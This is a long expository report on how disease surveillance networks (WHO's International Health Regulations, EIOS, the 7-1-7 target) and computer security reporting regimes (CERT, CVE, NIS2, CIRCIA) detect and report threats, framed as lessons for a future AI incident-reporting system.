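# Permanent detection and response networks for disease and computer security, and what an AI incident regime would need to copy

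## Threats that do not end and the networks that watch for them

A standing network is a permanent set of organisations that watches for a recurring threat and responds to it. The two most developed examples deal with infectious disease and computer security. Clinics, laboratories, ministries and the World Health Organization (WHO) share reports of unusual illness and send help to outbreaks. Computer response teams, software makers and government agencies share reports of break-ins and software flaws, and distribute fixes. Both networks have run for decades, and much of their design, such as fixed reporting duties, shared catalogues and experts on call, would make little sense if anyone expected the work to end. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) study these networks because AI may also pose a threat that does not end.

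### Why neither threat has a final solution

According to the 2013 paper *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, 60 to 80 percent of new human infections probably began in other animals, disproportionately rodents and bats. Most of the rest come from microbes that already live in people and change genetically, as the tuberculosis bacterium did when it became resistant to several drugs. Doctors can stop an outbreak of an animal virus among people, but the virus keeps circulating in animals and can cross to people again when someone touches the blood or secretions of an infected animal. Epidemiologists call such a crossing a spillover.

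Spillovers also seem to be getting more common. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* (Tao, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,998 dangerous spillovers between 1940 and 2021, which found that their frequency rose by about 5 percent a year. At that rate the annual number doubles roughly every 14 years. Some of the rise is probably due to laboratories detecting small outbreaks they once missed. But deaths, which Tao and colleagues consider the more reliable guide, rose faster, by 8.7 percent a year even without COVID-19.

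Anthony Fauci, who ran the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from 1984 to 2022, wrote an essay on leaving about how his field had changed. People had once considered the study of infectious disease a potentially static branch of medicine, according to NIH's *Dr. Fauci reflects on the perpetual challenge of infectious diseases* (2022), but HIV, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 followed. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg News' *Fauci Says Covid Shows Endless Threat of Infectious Disease* (2022), Fauci predicted that "we will continually be beset with new, emerging and reemerging infectious diseases".

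Smallpox is the only human disease that a deliberate campaign has wiped out. The virus had no known animal reservoir and no long-term carriers, survivors were immune practically for life, and the rash was so distinctive that health workers could search for cases by sight. By the time the intensified campaign began in 1967, they also had a highly effective vaccine that was easy to give, survived heat and protected people for years.

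The last naturally occurring outbreak came in October 1977, less than eleven years after that campaign began. Yet *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's own history of the campaign, warns that the programme "cannot serve as a template" for other diseases, because no other human infection combines all these features. Polio comes close, since it infects only humans and there are two vaccines against it. But about 95 percent of infected people have no symptoms or only general ones such as fever and headache (Quanta Magazine, 2019), so finding cases by sight does not work.

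Computer security has never eradicated a threat the way public health eradicated smallpox. Programmers make mistakes, some of which let an outsider take control of a machine, and every new program or version adds code that may contain more. These flaws are listed in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports two counts for 2026 as of mid-November, 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU. The figure for all of 2025 was 48,150. In June, the main international association of response teams had forecast about 66,000 for 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

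A doubling in the number of catalogued flaws does not mean that the danger has doubled. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools, so the count partly reflects how hard people are looking. Software makers can repair the flaws that friendly researchers find first. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers use had stayed at about 1.4 percent. But attackers are improving too, and a steady share of a much larger total means that they are using more flaws than before.

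Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). They suspect that intruders are using AI to compare programs before and after a repair. The comparison reveals the flaw, which intruders can then use to attack anyone who has not yet installed the new version. If that is right, intruders can learn directly from each fix, unlike a virus, which changes by chance and selection.

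### The chain of work

Four terms recur in accounts of these networks. A signal is unchecked information that may point to a threat, such as a rumour of deaths in a village or odd traffic on a server. An event is a signal that someone has checked and found to be real, or serious enough to investigate. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safeguard. A near miss is something that could have become an incident but did not, such as a flaw that the maker repairs before any intruder learns of it.

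The work itself follows six steps, in health and in computing alike:

1. Collect signals, from official reports and from anyone else who notices something.
2. Verify them, by sending investigators, testing samples or reproducing the flaw.
3. Notify whoever has the duty or the power to act, such as WHO or the maker of the software.
4. Warn the people at risk.
5. Respond, by treating patients and tracing their contacts, or by repairing programs and removing intruders.
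6. Review what happened, so that the next signal travels faster.

In practice the steps overlap, and people often begin to respond before they have finished verifying. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows the whole chain. WHO (2026) recorded an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May. Verification nearly failed because the provincial laboratory's standard Ebola test found nothing in 20 samples. The national laboratory in Kinshasa tested the samples by another method and on 15 May confirmed an Ebola-type virus in eight of them. Genetic sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual species.

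The Congolese government declared the outbreak that same day, and Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller from Congo. WHO worked with both countries' reporting offices on the official notification. On 16 May its Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alert under international health law. The response was already under way, with field teams, protective equipment and border screening. No licensed vaccine or specific treatment existed for this virus, so the response depended on isolating patients, tracing contacts and burying the dead safely.

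Global alarm followed the first alert within eleven days, but the review step showed that the alert itself had come weeks or perhaps months late. The first patient known at the time, a health worker, had fallen ill on 24 April. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reports earlier signs: the Congolese Red Cross described widespread fear in Mongbwalu from 30 March after a series of deaths, and US government researchers judged a spillover in mid or late February plausible. Health workers had mistaken several early cases for more common diseases, including malaria.

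WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Late detection was not the only cause of that toll, since WHO names rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. But early detection was the easiest opportunity to limit the outbreak.

A software case from December 2025 went through the same steps in days. Researchers found a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and reported it to the toolkit's maintainers. The flaw let an attacker with no password run programs of their choice on the server by sending a specially built web request. It received the identifier CVE-2025-55182 and a severity score of 10 out of 10. During the checking, a second, associated identifier was rejected, according to the record in GCVE, a public database of flaws.

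React's maintainers published their notice on 3 December. A day later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in React Server Components and Next.js* (2025) told users to update immediately. The US government added the flaw to its list of those that attackers already use and gave federal agencies until 12 December to apply the fix or stop using the product. By then criminals were exploiting it in ransomware attacks, locking victims' files and demanding payment. If every operator had updated in time, the flaw would have been a near miss rather than a source of real incidents.

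The review came quickly as well. On 11 December, React (2025) announced fixes for further flaws in the same component and explained that after a critical disclosure, researchers commonly examine the neighbouring code and test whether they can get around the first fix. The same thing had happened after Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. The review of one case therefore supplied the first signals of the next, which illustrates why the work does not end.

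### The institutions, in order of founding

International cooperation on disease began with cholera, which caught nineteenth-century Europe unprepared. From 1851, governments met in a series of sanitary conferences to agree on common measures against diseases that spread through trade. *The globalization of public health* traces how a century of such conferences and treaties led to WHO and, by the end of 1951, to a single set of international rules.

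WHO's member states renamed those rules the International Health Regulations in 1969. The regulations originally covered six diseases, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to three: cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A government that found an alarming new disease not on the list had no duty under the regulations to report it.

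In 1988, after a self-copying program known as the Morris worm disabled a sizeable part of the early internet, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the first such institution for computer security, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The center gave people one place to report break-ins and flaws. Other countries and companies soon set up their own teams. In 1990 several of these teams formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association that helps teams find and trust one another. Its chief executive, Chris Gibson, argued in a February 2026 FIRST press release that the organisations that recover fastest have trusted networks in place before a crisis. He has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible, because it is hard to start building contacts during a break-in.

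CVE followed in 1999. Security companies had been using different names for the same flaw, so MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, started the catalogue to give each publicly known flaw one identifier.

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) dates from April 2000. Many organisations were already sending teams to epidemics, but they coordinated too little, and none could supply every kind of help alone. WHO therefore brought 121 representatives of 67 institutions to Geneva to build a common network, according to its *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025). Today GOARN has more than 310 member institutions and sends experts and supplies to affected countries that request them.

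The newest of the group is the 2005 version of the International Health Regulations (IHR), which WHO's members adopted on 23 May 2005 and which took effect on 15 June 2007, according to the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. It replaced the short list of diseases with a duty that covers any potential international health emergency, whatever the cause. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, ranked the new rules among the most radical changes in this body of law since the mid-nineteenth century. WHO's members had asked for the revision in 1995, a decade before they adopted it, and the SARS epidemic of 2003 made it urgent.

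Governments have tended to build these institutions just after a failure showed the need for them. Cholera prompted the International Sanitary Conferences, the Morris worm prompted the creation of the CERT Coordination Center, and SARS played a roughly similar role in the revision of the International Health Regulations (IHR).

### Why people concerned with AI study them

The case for applying these networks to AI depends on whether the danger from advanced AI will persist. Developers keep releasing new models, each with abilities and faults that testing may not fully reveal, and the people who want to misuse them learn as they go. In this respect, the danger resembles software flaws and disease spillovers more than smallpox, which was eradicated. If it has no end point, no single law or safety technique will eliminate it, and society needs a permanent watch as well as one-time fixes. Somebody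 would have to decide what counts as a signal, who checks it and who must hear about it. Health officials and security teams have already had to answer those questions, and have sometimes answered them badly.

The opposing view is that the danger could end if researchers find a lasting technical way to make AI systems safe, or if governments agree to prevent dangerous systems from being built and enforce that agreement.

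Smallpox is the natural precedent for that hope. The campaign against it was a special programme with a ten-year goal, not a standing network. Even so, WHO required at least two years of close surveillance and special searches after a country's last known case before an independent commission would consider declaring the country free of the disease. The World Health Assembly did not endorse global eradication until May 1980.

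## Deciding what must be reported, by whom and how fast

Lawmakers can either list what people must report or set a test that officials apply to any event. The International Health Regulations of 1969 used a list, which was down to three diseases by the 1980s. AIDS spread around the world in that decade without triggering any duty under the regulations.

A list of diseases is quick to apply, a laboratory result usually settles the matter, and officials have little room to argue, although several governments have avoided the word cholera by reporting "acute watery diarrhoea" instead. The larger weakness is that a list can't include diseases that haven't been discovered yet.

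The 2005 regulations rely mainly on a test to decide what must be reported. Governments must report every event on their territory that "may constitute" a public health emergency of international concern. A government therefore has to report even a possible emergency, and WHO's Director-General decides later whether it is a real one. The regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that disease here means any illness or medical condition, whatever its source, that does or could threaten human health. Chemical and radioactive hazards therefore count too, a change that *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* ranks as a major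 innovation.

### The four questions

Annex 2 of the regulations contains a flow chart, called the decision instrument, that officials use to decide whether to notify WHO. They must always report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS.

A second group of diseases, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, does not require notice automatically, but officials must always put an outbreak of one of them through the test. They must do the same with any other event that could matter internationally, including one whose cause nobody knows. The test has four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* gives as follows:

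1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international trade or travel?

The government must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Otherwise, it need not notify WHO yet, but its officials should go through the questions again as they learn more.

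Suppose a provincial hospital reports nine adults with severe pneumonia in two weeks. Three have died, and tests for the usual causes have found nothing. The impact is serious and the event is unusual, so the government must notify WHO, even though nobody yet knows whether the illness passes between people.

Suppose instead that the laboratory finds *Legionella*, a bacterium that people inhale in mist from contaminated water systems, and that inspectors trace it to one hotel's cooling tower. The impact is just as serious, but the cause is familiar, so the answer to the second question becomes no. *Legionella* almost never passes from person to person, and governments are unlikely to close their borders because of one contaminated cooling tower, so the other two answers are also no. With only one yes, there is no duty to notify. If many guests had already flown home and some had fallen ill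 abroad, an official could reasonably answer yes to the third question, and notification would be required. Another official might still answer no, on the grounds that the guests had travelled but the disease was not spreading. The annex gives examples to guide such judgements, but they are not binding.

Each country must be able to assess an urgent report at national level within 48 hours, and it must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. If the hospital's report reaches the health ministry at nine on Monday morning, WHO should hear of it by nine on Thursday morning. But neither limit covers the time before the ministry knows. Local health workers must report "immediately", which is not defined in hours, and they can only report what they have recognised. In the Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2026, most of the delay came before the ministry knew.

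*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* found the test sensitive, meaning it catches most of the events that matter. It is much less specific, because its criteria are broad and officials who follow them will also report many events that turn out to be unimportant. The paper argues that this is acceptable while notices are few, since missing a real emergency is worse. It recommends tighter definitions of "serious" and "unusual", and regular training for the staff who apply them, if governments start to use the test more systematically. But criteria that fit past outbreaks too closely would bring back the main fault of the old list.

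### Focal points and unofficial reports

Every country must maintain a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point sends urgent notices on the state's behalf and gathers information from hospitals, ports, laboratories and other ministries. WHO keeps matching contact points. Neither side has to search for the right official during a crisis, but a focal point can pass on only what its government allows.

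The regulations therefore give WHO other ways to learn of an outbreak that a government hides, including reports from other governments. A state that finds evidence of a risk outside its territory, such as an infected traveller or a contaminated shipment, must tell WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable.

Under the older rules, WHO depended on what governments officially told it. Now it can also assess reports from anyone else, including journalists and doctors, and ask the state concerned to verify them. The state must reply within 24 hours and supply the information it has. If the state turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough.

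The early days of COVID-19 showed both the use and the limits of this power. WHO learned from public sources on 31 December 2019 of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and it asked the Chinese authorities about it the next day. They supplied information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit had passed, and faced no penalty for the delay.

A government that reports first gets some confidentiality. WHO generally may not share an official notice with other states until certain conditions apply, such as WHO having declared an emergency or confirmed international spread. Unofficial reports do not have the same protection, so governments have a modest reason to notify early, although the protection helps little once the news is public.

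### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The amendments did not change the two-yes rule or the 24-hour notice. The main changes to the reporting articles replace "may" with "should". A state that lacks the information to complete the test should now keep WHO advised, and WHO should now share information about a serious risk when a state refuses to collaborate. "Should" is still weaker than "shall", the word the regulations use for a duty. The amendments also add a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one.

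The changes to national institutions go further. Each state must now name a National IHR Authority to coordinate the regulations across its government, whereas the focal point mainly handles communication. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, explain that many countries had left coordination to the national health agency, which caused problems in acute emergencies. A state may give both jobs to one body, as China did. Latvia's ambulance service, already the focal point, took on the second role until the government could choose a permanent authority.

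The amendments also create a committee of all member states to review how well countries carry out the regulations. Previously the World Health Assembly had to do this in a few hours of its annual session. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body with stronger powers over compliance, but the final text makes the committee "facilitative and consultative" and expressly non-punitive, so it can only help a state that reports late.

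The committee scheduled its first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026. In *WHO*, a commentary for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) objected that the draft rules gave the committee no explicit power to review WHO's own work and let its chair and vice-chair pick its technical advisers with help from WHO staff. The objection reflects a wider complaint from poorer countries that the regulations oblige them to supply information but guarantee them little in return.

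Eleven states rejected the amendments in 2025: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States, which has since left WHO. All but Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States explained that their parliaments or other domestic procedures needed more time. By July 2026 the list had changed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) names five EU countries that had rejected the amendments: Austria, the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and Slovakia. It does not name Germany, presumably because the German parliament had finished its work.

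Two parties accepted the changes with reservations: Switzerland on the new duty to address misinformation, and the Holy See on financing and dispute settlement. France, Ireland, South Africa and several others asked for an extra year to adjust their laws.

A state that only rejects the amendments is still bound by the older text, including its reporting duties, so the rejections do little damage to early warning. They do more damage to the new committee, because it is unclear whether a state that has not accepted the committee can take part in it.

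### Staged deadlines in computer security

Computer security laws require companies and other organisations, rather than governments, to report incidents, and the newer laws divide each report into stages. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of important services, such as hospitals, power grids and water supply, to report any "significant" incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Like the health regulations, the directive uses a test rather than a list to determine what must be reported.

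Suppose a hospital discovers on Friday night that criminals have locked its files. By Saturday night it must send an early warning that states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. By Monday night it must send a first assessment of the damage and any technical traces that other organisations could search for on their own systems. A final report on the cause and the remedy is due within a month of that second notice.

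The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies a similar timetable to makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules. A manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting the product's security. For a flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, which makes sense because an earlier report could not describe the remedy.

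The American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It also requires updates when they learn something substantially new. Operators don't have to file these reports until a final rule from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

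| Rules | First notice | Second notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHR | 24 hours after assessment | Continuing updates, no fixed date | None |
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after second notice |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaw | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | 14 days after a fix or workaround |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after second notice |
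| CIRCIA, incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Prompt updates | Notice once the incident is over |
| CIRCIA, ransom | 24 hours after payment | Prompt updates | None |

If the law required a single full report, the hospital would have to decide on Saturday whether to wait until it understood the attack, while the same criminals moved on to other hospitals, or send guesses that it might later have to defend. The early warning requires so little information that the hospital can answer honestly within a day. The final report then gives the cause, which the people fighting the attack could not have known at the start. The health regulations have no equivalent of the final report. A government must keep WHO informed during an event, but it has no deadline for explaining what went wrong.

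When each clock starts also matters. An organisation under NIS2 has 24 hours from when it becomes aware of a significant incident, whereas a health ministry's 24 hours begin only after an assessment that may itself take two days.

Reporting in stages adds work for people who are often also trying to remove the intruder, and one attack may fall under several laws with different forms and recipients. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point through which companies could file reports under several EU laws at once. Delays by governments have also been a problem, because NIS2 is a directive and binds companies only through national legislation. Governments had until October 2024 to pass that legislation. In May 2025 the Commission was still formally warning 19 of them, and Germany's law took effect only that December.

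### When reporting brings punishment

Under the health regulations, a government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism within days, but there is no fine for staying silent. No reporting deadline can fix this weakness. The regulations provide for arbitration of disputes, but only between states that have agreed to it.

India suffered such losses in 1994, when pneumonic plague broke out in Surat. Plague was on the old list, and the regulations of the time limited what other governments could demand of travellers and cargo. Several countries stopped flights from India or refused Indian goods anyway. The disease killed about 50 people, and estimates of the lost trade and tourism range from one to two billion dollars.

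The 2005 revision did not stop this. South Africa reported the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021, after identifying it with scientists in Botswana. Within days, many countries barred travellers from all of southern Africa. The bans came too late to keep the variant out, since Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken before South Africa's announcement. *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?*, an October 2026 proposal in Think Global Health, argues that when reporting an outbreak brings such losses, hiding it becomes economically rational.

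Governments can still impose these bans, because Article 43 of the regulations lets a state go beyond WHO's advice if it can justify doing so on scientific grounds. Negotiators tried to narrow that freedom in 2024, but the only change they agreed on lets the Director-General help the states concerned talk to each other.

Under the fourth question of the decision instrument, a significant risk of trade or travel restrictions counts as a reason to notify WHO. A government's duty to report is therefore stronger when it has more reason to fear the consequences of reporting.

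The risk of sanctions clearly gives governments a reason not to report, but none of this proves that it is a common cause of silence. South Africa reported promptly despite the risk, and cases of successful concealment can't be counted. Computer security laws do more to address this incentive. Under NIS2, notifying does not by itself increase an organisation's liability, and the largest operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if they fail to report. CIRCIA bars regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its report alone. Such rules work because a government can both punish and protect a company, whereas no one has that power over governments.

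### Paying governments to report

It may be possible to reward countries for reporting outbreaks even if nobody can punish them for staying silent. The Think Global Health proposal calls for governments and development banks to set up a fund or insurance scheme that pays countries quickly after they report a dangerous outbreak. It compares these payments to the compensation that farmers receive for diseased livestock.

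Payment would follow automatically once WHO declared an international emergency. The amount would depend only on a country's income group, with poorer countries receiving more and rich ones nothing, so nobody would have to spend months assessing the damage. Under this plan, Congo and Uganda could have received money soon after reporting the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

Automatic payment is attractive, but it can fail if the trigger is badly chosen. The World Bank launched a pandemic insurance scheme in 2017 that paid out when an outbreak passed set thresholds, though it did not reward reporting as such. It paid nothing during the Congolese Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020, which killed more than 2,200 people, because the formula required 20 deaths in a second country. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in the spring of 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world.

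A declared emergency is a simpler trigger for payment and usually an earlier one. But it would probably pay nothing to a country that reports an outbreak on the first day and stops it within its borders, because no emergency would be declared. It would not have helped South Africa and Botswana either, because COVID-19 was already an official emergency when they identified omicron, and their report led to no new declaration. Linking money to the declaration would also give affected governments a reason to press WHO for one, although at present they more often have reason to press against it.

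The fund could instead pay a smaller sum for any prompt notice that WHO verifies. That would reward early reports directly, but it could attract trivial ones, and donors would have to be willing to pay for outbreaks that never became widely known. Neither version is likely to cover losses as large as India's in 1994.

Some poorer countries would rather be rewarded with reliable access to vaccines and medicines. The 2024 amendments move a little way towards this by requiring WHO to work to remove barriers to access during emergencies, but they do not guarantee supplies to a country that reports an outbreak. Habibi and colleagues doubt that the change will be enough, because the duty falls mainly on WHO, which does not control patents, factories or national stockpiles.

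Money and medicines also can't influence a government that doesn't know it has an outbreak. They could not have shortened the delay in Congo in 2026, when weeks passed before anyone identified Ebola.

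## Finding events that nobody has reported

An official report reaches WHO only after a sick person has seen a health worker, the health worker has suspected something unusual, and officials at several levels have passed the suspicion on. Any of these steps can fail. The patient may stay at home, the doctor may mistake the illness for malaria, or the ministry may wait for a laboratory result or a minister's approval. Routine reporting forms also use a fixed list of illnesses, so they have no row for a new one.

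Health agencies therefore add event-based surveillance, searching news, rumours and other informal sources for signs of a threat. A local reporter may hear about an unusual number of funerals before the health ministry does, and doesn't need permission to write about them.

### From a news story to a risk assessment

Suppose a newspaper in a river town reports that eleven people have gone to hospital with fever and bleeding after a funeral. Software that checks thousands of websites collects the article, translates it and labels it by place and likely disease. It also groups it with copies of the story on other sites.

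An analyst then decides whether the story deserves attention. The analyst checks whether dengue, which can also cause bleeding, is in season there, whether the newspaper is usually reliable, and whether anyone else describes the same thing. Analysts drop most items after these checks.

If this one does, WHO asks the country's national focal point to verify it. The focal point calls the district health office, which sends someone to examine the patients and take samples. Suppose that person finds nine patients rather than eleven, and that all nine helped prepare the same body for burial. The signal is now an event, even though no laboratory has identified the disease.

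The last step is to judge how much the event matters. According to its *Alert and response*, WHO makes an initial risk assessment of every verified event. Since 2016 it has also had a formal method for a deeper assessment when a country may need its help. Assessors estimate how likely the disease is to spread and how much harm it would do. They can easily mean different things by "moderate", so Brankston, Dulong and colleagues (2026) had experts agree on standard definitions for Canada's public health agency in *Using a consensus-based approach to build a threat assessment tool*.

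Very few stories get as far as the one about the funeral. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) publishes the numbers, and three weeks from the summer of 2026 look like this:

| Week | Raw signals screened | Chosen for assessment | Escalated for action | New events verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | 666,000 | 36 | 23 | 4 |
| 29 June–5 July | 672,000 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 17–23 August | 604,275 | 31 | 21 | 2 |

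Over the three weeks, WHO verified about one new event for every 240,000 raw signals. The ratio is approximate because staff may verify an event weeks after the first signal. Many sites carry the same story, and many stories concern outbreaks that WHO already knows about, so the other signals weren't all false. In the week that began on 29 June, 14 signals passed the first screening, compared with 31 in the August week, but WHO verified the same number of events in both weeks. In mid-June it verified four.

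These counts exclude any events the search missed. In the August week WHO listed no public signals from the Eastern Mediterranean or the Western Pacific, and it warned readers not to conclude that nothing had happened there. News searches work less well in places with few journalists and internet connections, where many outbreaks begin. South Sudan partly makes up for this with a telephone number, 6666, that anyone can call to report a suspected outbreak.

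### ProMED, GPHIN and EIOS

ProMED, the oldest of the three main systems, began in 1994 as an email list that anyone could join. Specialists screen and investigate each report before posting it, and in the early 2000s the volunteer moderators spent three to six hours a day on this. ProMED now has team members in more than 24 countries.

ProMED has become less open because of a shortage of money. MacKinnon, who headed the society that owns it, wrote in *Statement on the future of ProMED* that it needed a new business model to pay for staff, technology and emails to 20,000 subscribers. ProMED then introduced subscriptions, which limit free users to five full posts a month. A doctor in a small clinic can probably still send in a report, but has less reason to follow the list.

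Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which dates from 1997, was the first large system to search the news automatically and have analysts check the results. It covers nine languages, and in the early 2020s it supplied about a fifth of the material in WHO's platform. It issued no alerts between May 2019 and August 2020, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ottawa revives its global disease monitoring agency* (2020). But its analysts kept working, and around the end of December 2019 they picked up reports of the Wuhan pneumonia and passed them to Canadian health officials, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021).

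WHO's platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), brings these and many other sources together so a health ministry doesn't have to build its own search system. More than 110 member states and about 30 organisations use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, which describes the launch of version 2.0 in October 2025. The new version has more sources and more AI functions. WHO had acknowledged in its *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) Strategy 2024—2026* that the platform grew faster than its technology could handle.

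According to the EIOS newsletter, health officials, vets, environmental regulators and disaster managers in Ghana scan the media together on the platform. If an illness spreads from livestock to farmers, someone is then more likely to connect the animal and human cases.

The three systems are only partly independent. EIOS collects posts from ProMED and articles from GPHIN, so an analyst who sees the same outbreak in all three may be seeing repeats of one newspaper story.

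### How SARS and COVID-19 came to outside notice

The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. Eleven days later GPHIN picked up news reports of an influenza outbreak in mainland China. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about it on 5 and 11 December. They replied on 12 December with test results for 23 influenza viruses, all but one of them the common type B, and said that the number of cases was normal for the season.

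The answer reassured WHO and may well have been accurate. Investigators later concluded that influenza and SARS had probably been spreading in Guangdong at the same time.

Another two months passed before WHO's Beijing office received an email, on 10 February 2003, about a disease in Guangdong that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. ProMED carried news of the outbreak the same day, according to Hitt's *Early inklings about SARS*. On 11 February, 87 days after the first known case, the Chinese health ministry officially reported 305 cases to WHO. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March.

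ProMED was one day ahead of the official notice. GPHIN was eleven weeks ahead, but its lead was useless because nobody outside China could tell a new pneumonia from influenza without samples from the right patients.

Outsiders learned of COVID-19 much sooner. Xu (2020), in *Timeline*, puts the first known case on 8 December 2019, though researchers later disputed that date. Wuhan's health commission learned of a family cluster of three cases on 26 December and told the national authorities on 30 December. The next day, WHO's China office found a statement about "viral pneumonia" on the commission's website, and EIOS picked up a media report on ProMED about the same patients. Chinese officials gave WHO information on 3 January, and WHO sent a detailed notice to all member states on 5 January (WHO, 2020).

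WHO's own office raised the first alert about the cluster. WHO made this clear in a fuller chronology it published later, as an AFP story in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, explained. Many early accounts, including Xu's, say instead that China reported the cluster on 31 December. A local authority had published the news, but no government had sent it to WHO, which would probably have learned of it later without people and software searching for such statements.

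The first informal signal of COVID-19 came 23 days after the first known case, compared with 86 days for the ProMED report on SARS. Yet health workers stopped SARS within four months of the first global alert and never stopped COVID-19. People often spread COVID-19 before they felt ill, which was rare with SARS, so the same delay did far more harm.

### Sewage and genomes

People shed many viruses in their faeces, sometimes before they feel ill or without ever becoming ill. Laboratories can therefore track an infection in a city by testing its sewage, without waiting for anyone to see a doctor.

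In the spring of 2020, researchers at Yale University tested sludge from the treatment plant in New Haven, Connecticut, every day. The amount of coronavirus in the sludge rose and fell six to eight days before the reported number of positive tests. It was only one to four days ahead of hospital admissions, and at most two days ahead of positive tests counted by the date of the swab. Most of the apparent warning time came from slow reporting of test results, so a city that returns results overnight would get much less warning from testing its sewage.

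Genomic surveillance shows which strain is spreading. Laboratories read the genetic code of viruses from patients or sewage and compare it with earlier samples. Scientists in southern Africa found omicron this way.

Sewage testing needs sewers, and most of the villages and mining camps where animal viruses cross to people have none. A standard test also finds only the virus it was designed to detect, which is why the first laboratory to test for Ebola in Ituri in 2026 missed it.

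### Measuring speed: the 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed a standard for judging this work. Health services should detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days.

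Who passes depends on how the terms are defined. Emergence is the day the first patient developed symptoms if the disease is not normally present, or the day cases rose above a set level if it is always present. Detection is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system. The seven actions are to send investigators, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, treat patients safely, start protective measures in the community, inform the public and set up coordination.

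The measured delay gets longer whenever investigators find an earlier case. Health authorities missed the first target for the 2026 Ebola outbreak by four days if it began with the first patient known at the time, and by months if it began in February.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials in each country reconstructed the dates from records and listed the causes of delay. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 events in Thailand. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026) assessed 18 outbreaks in South Sudan.

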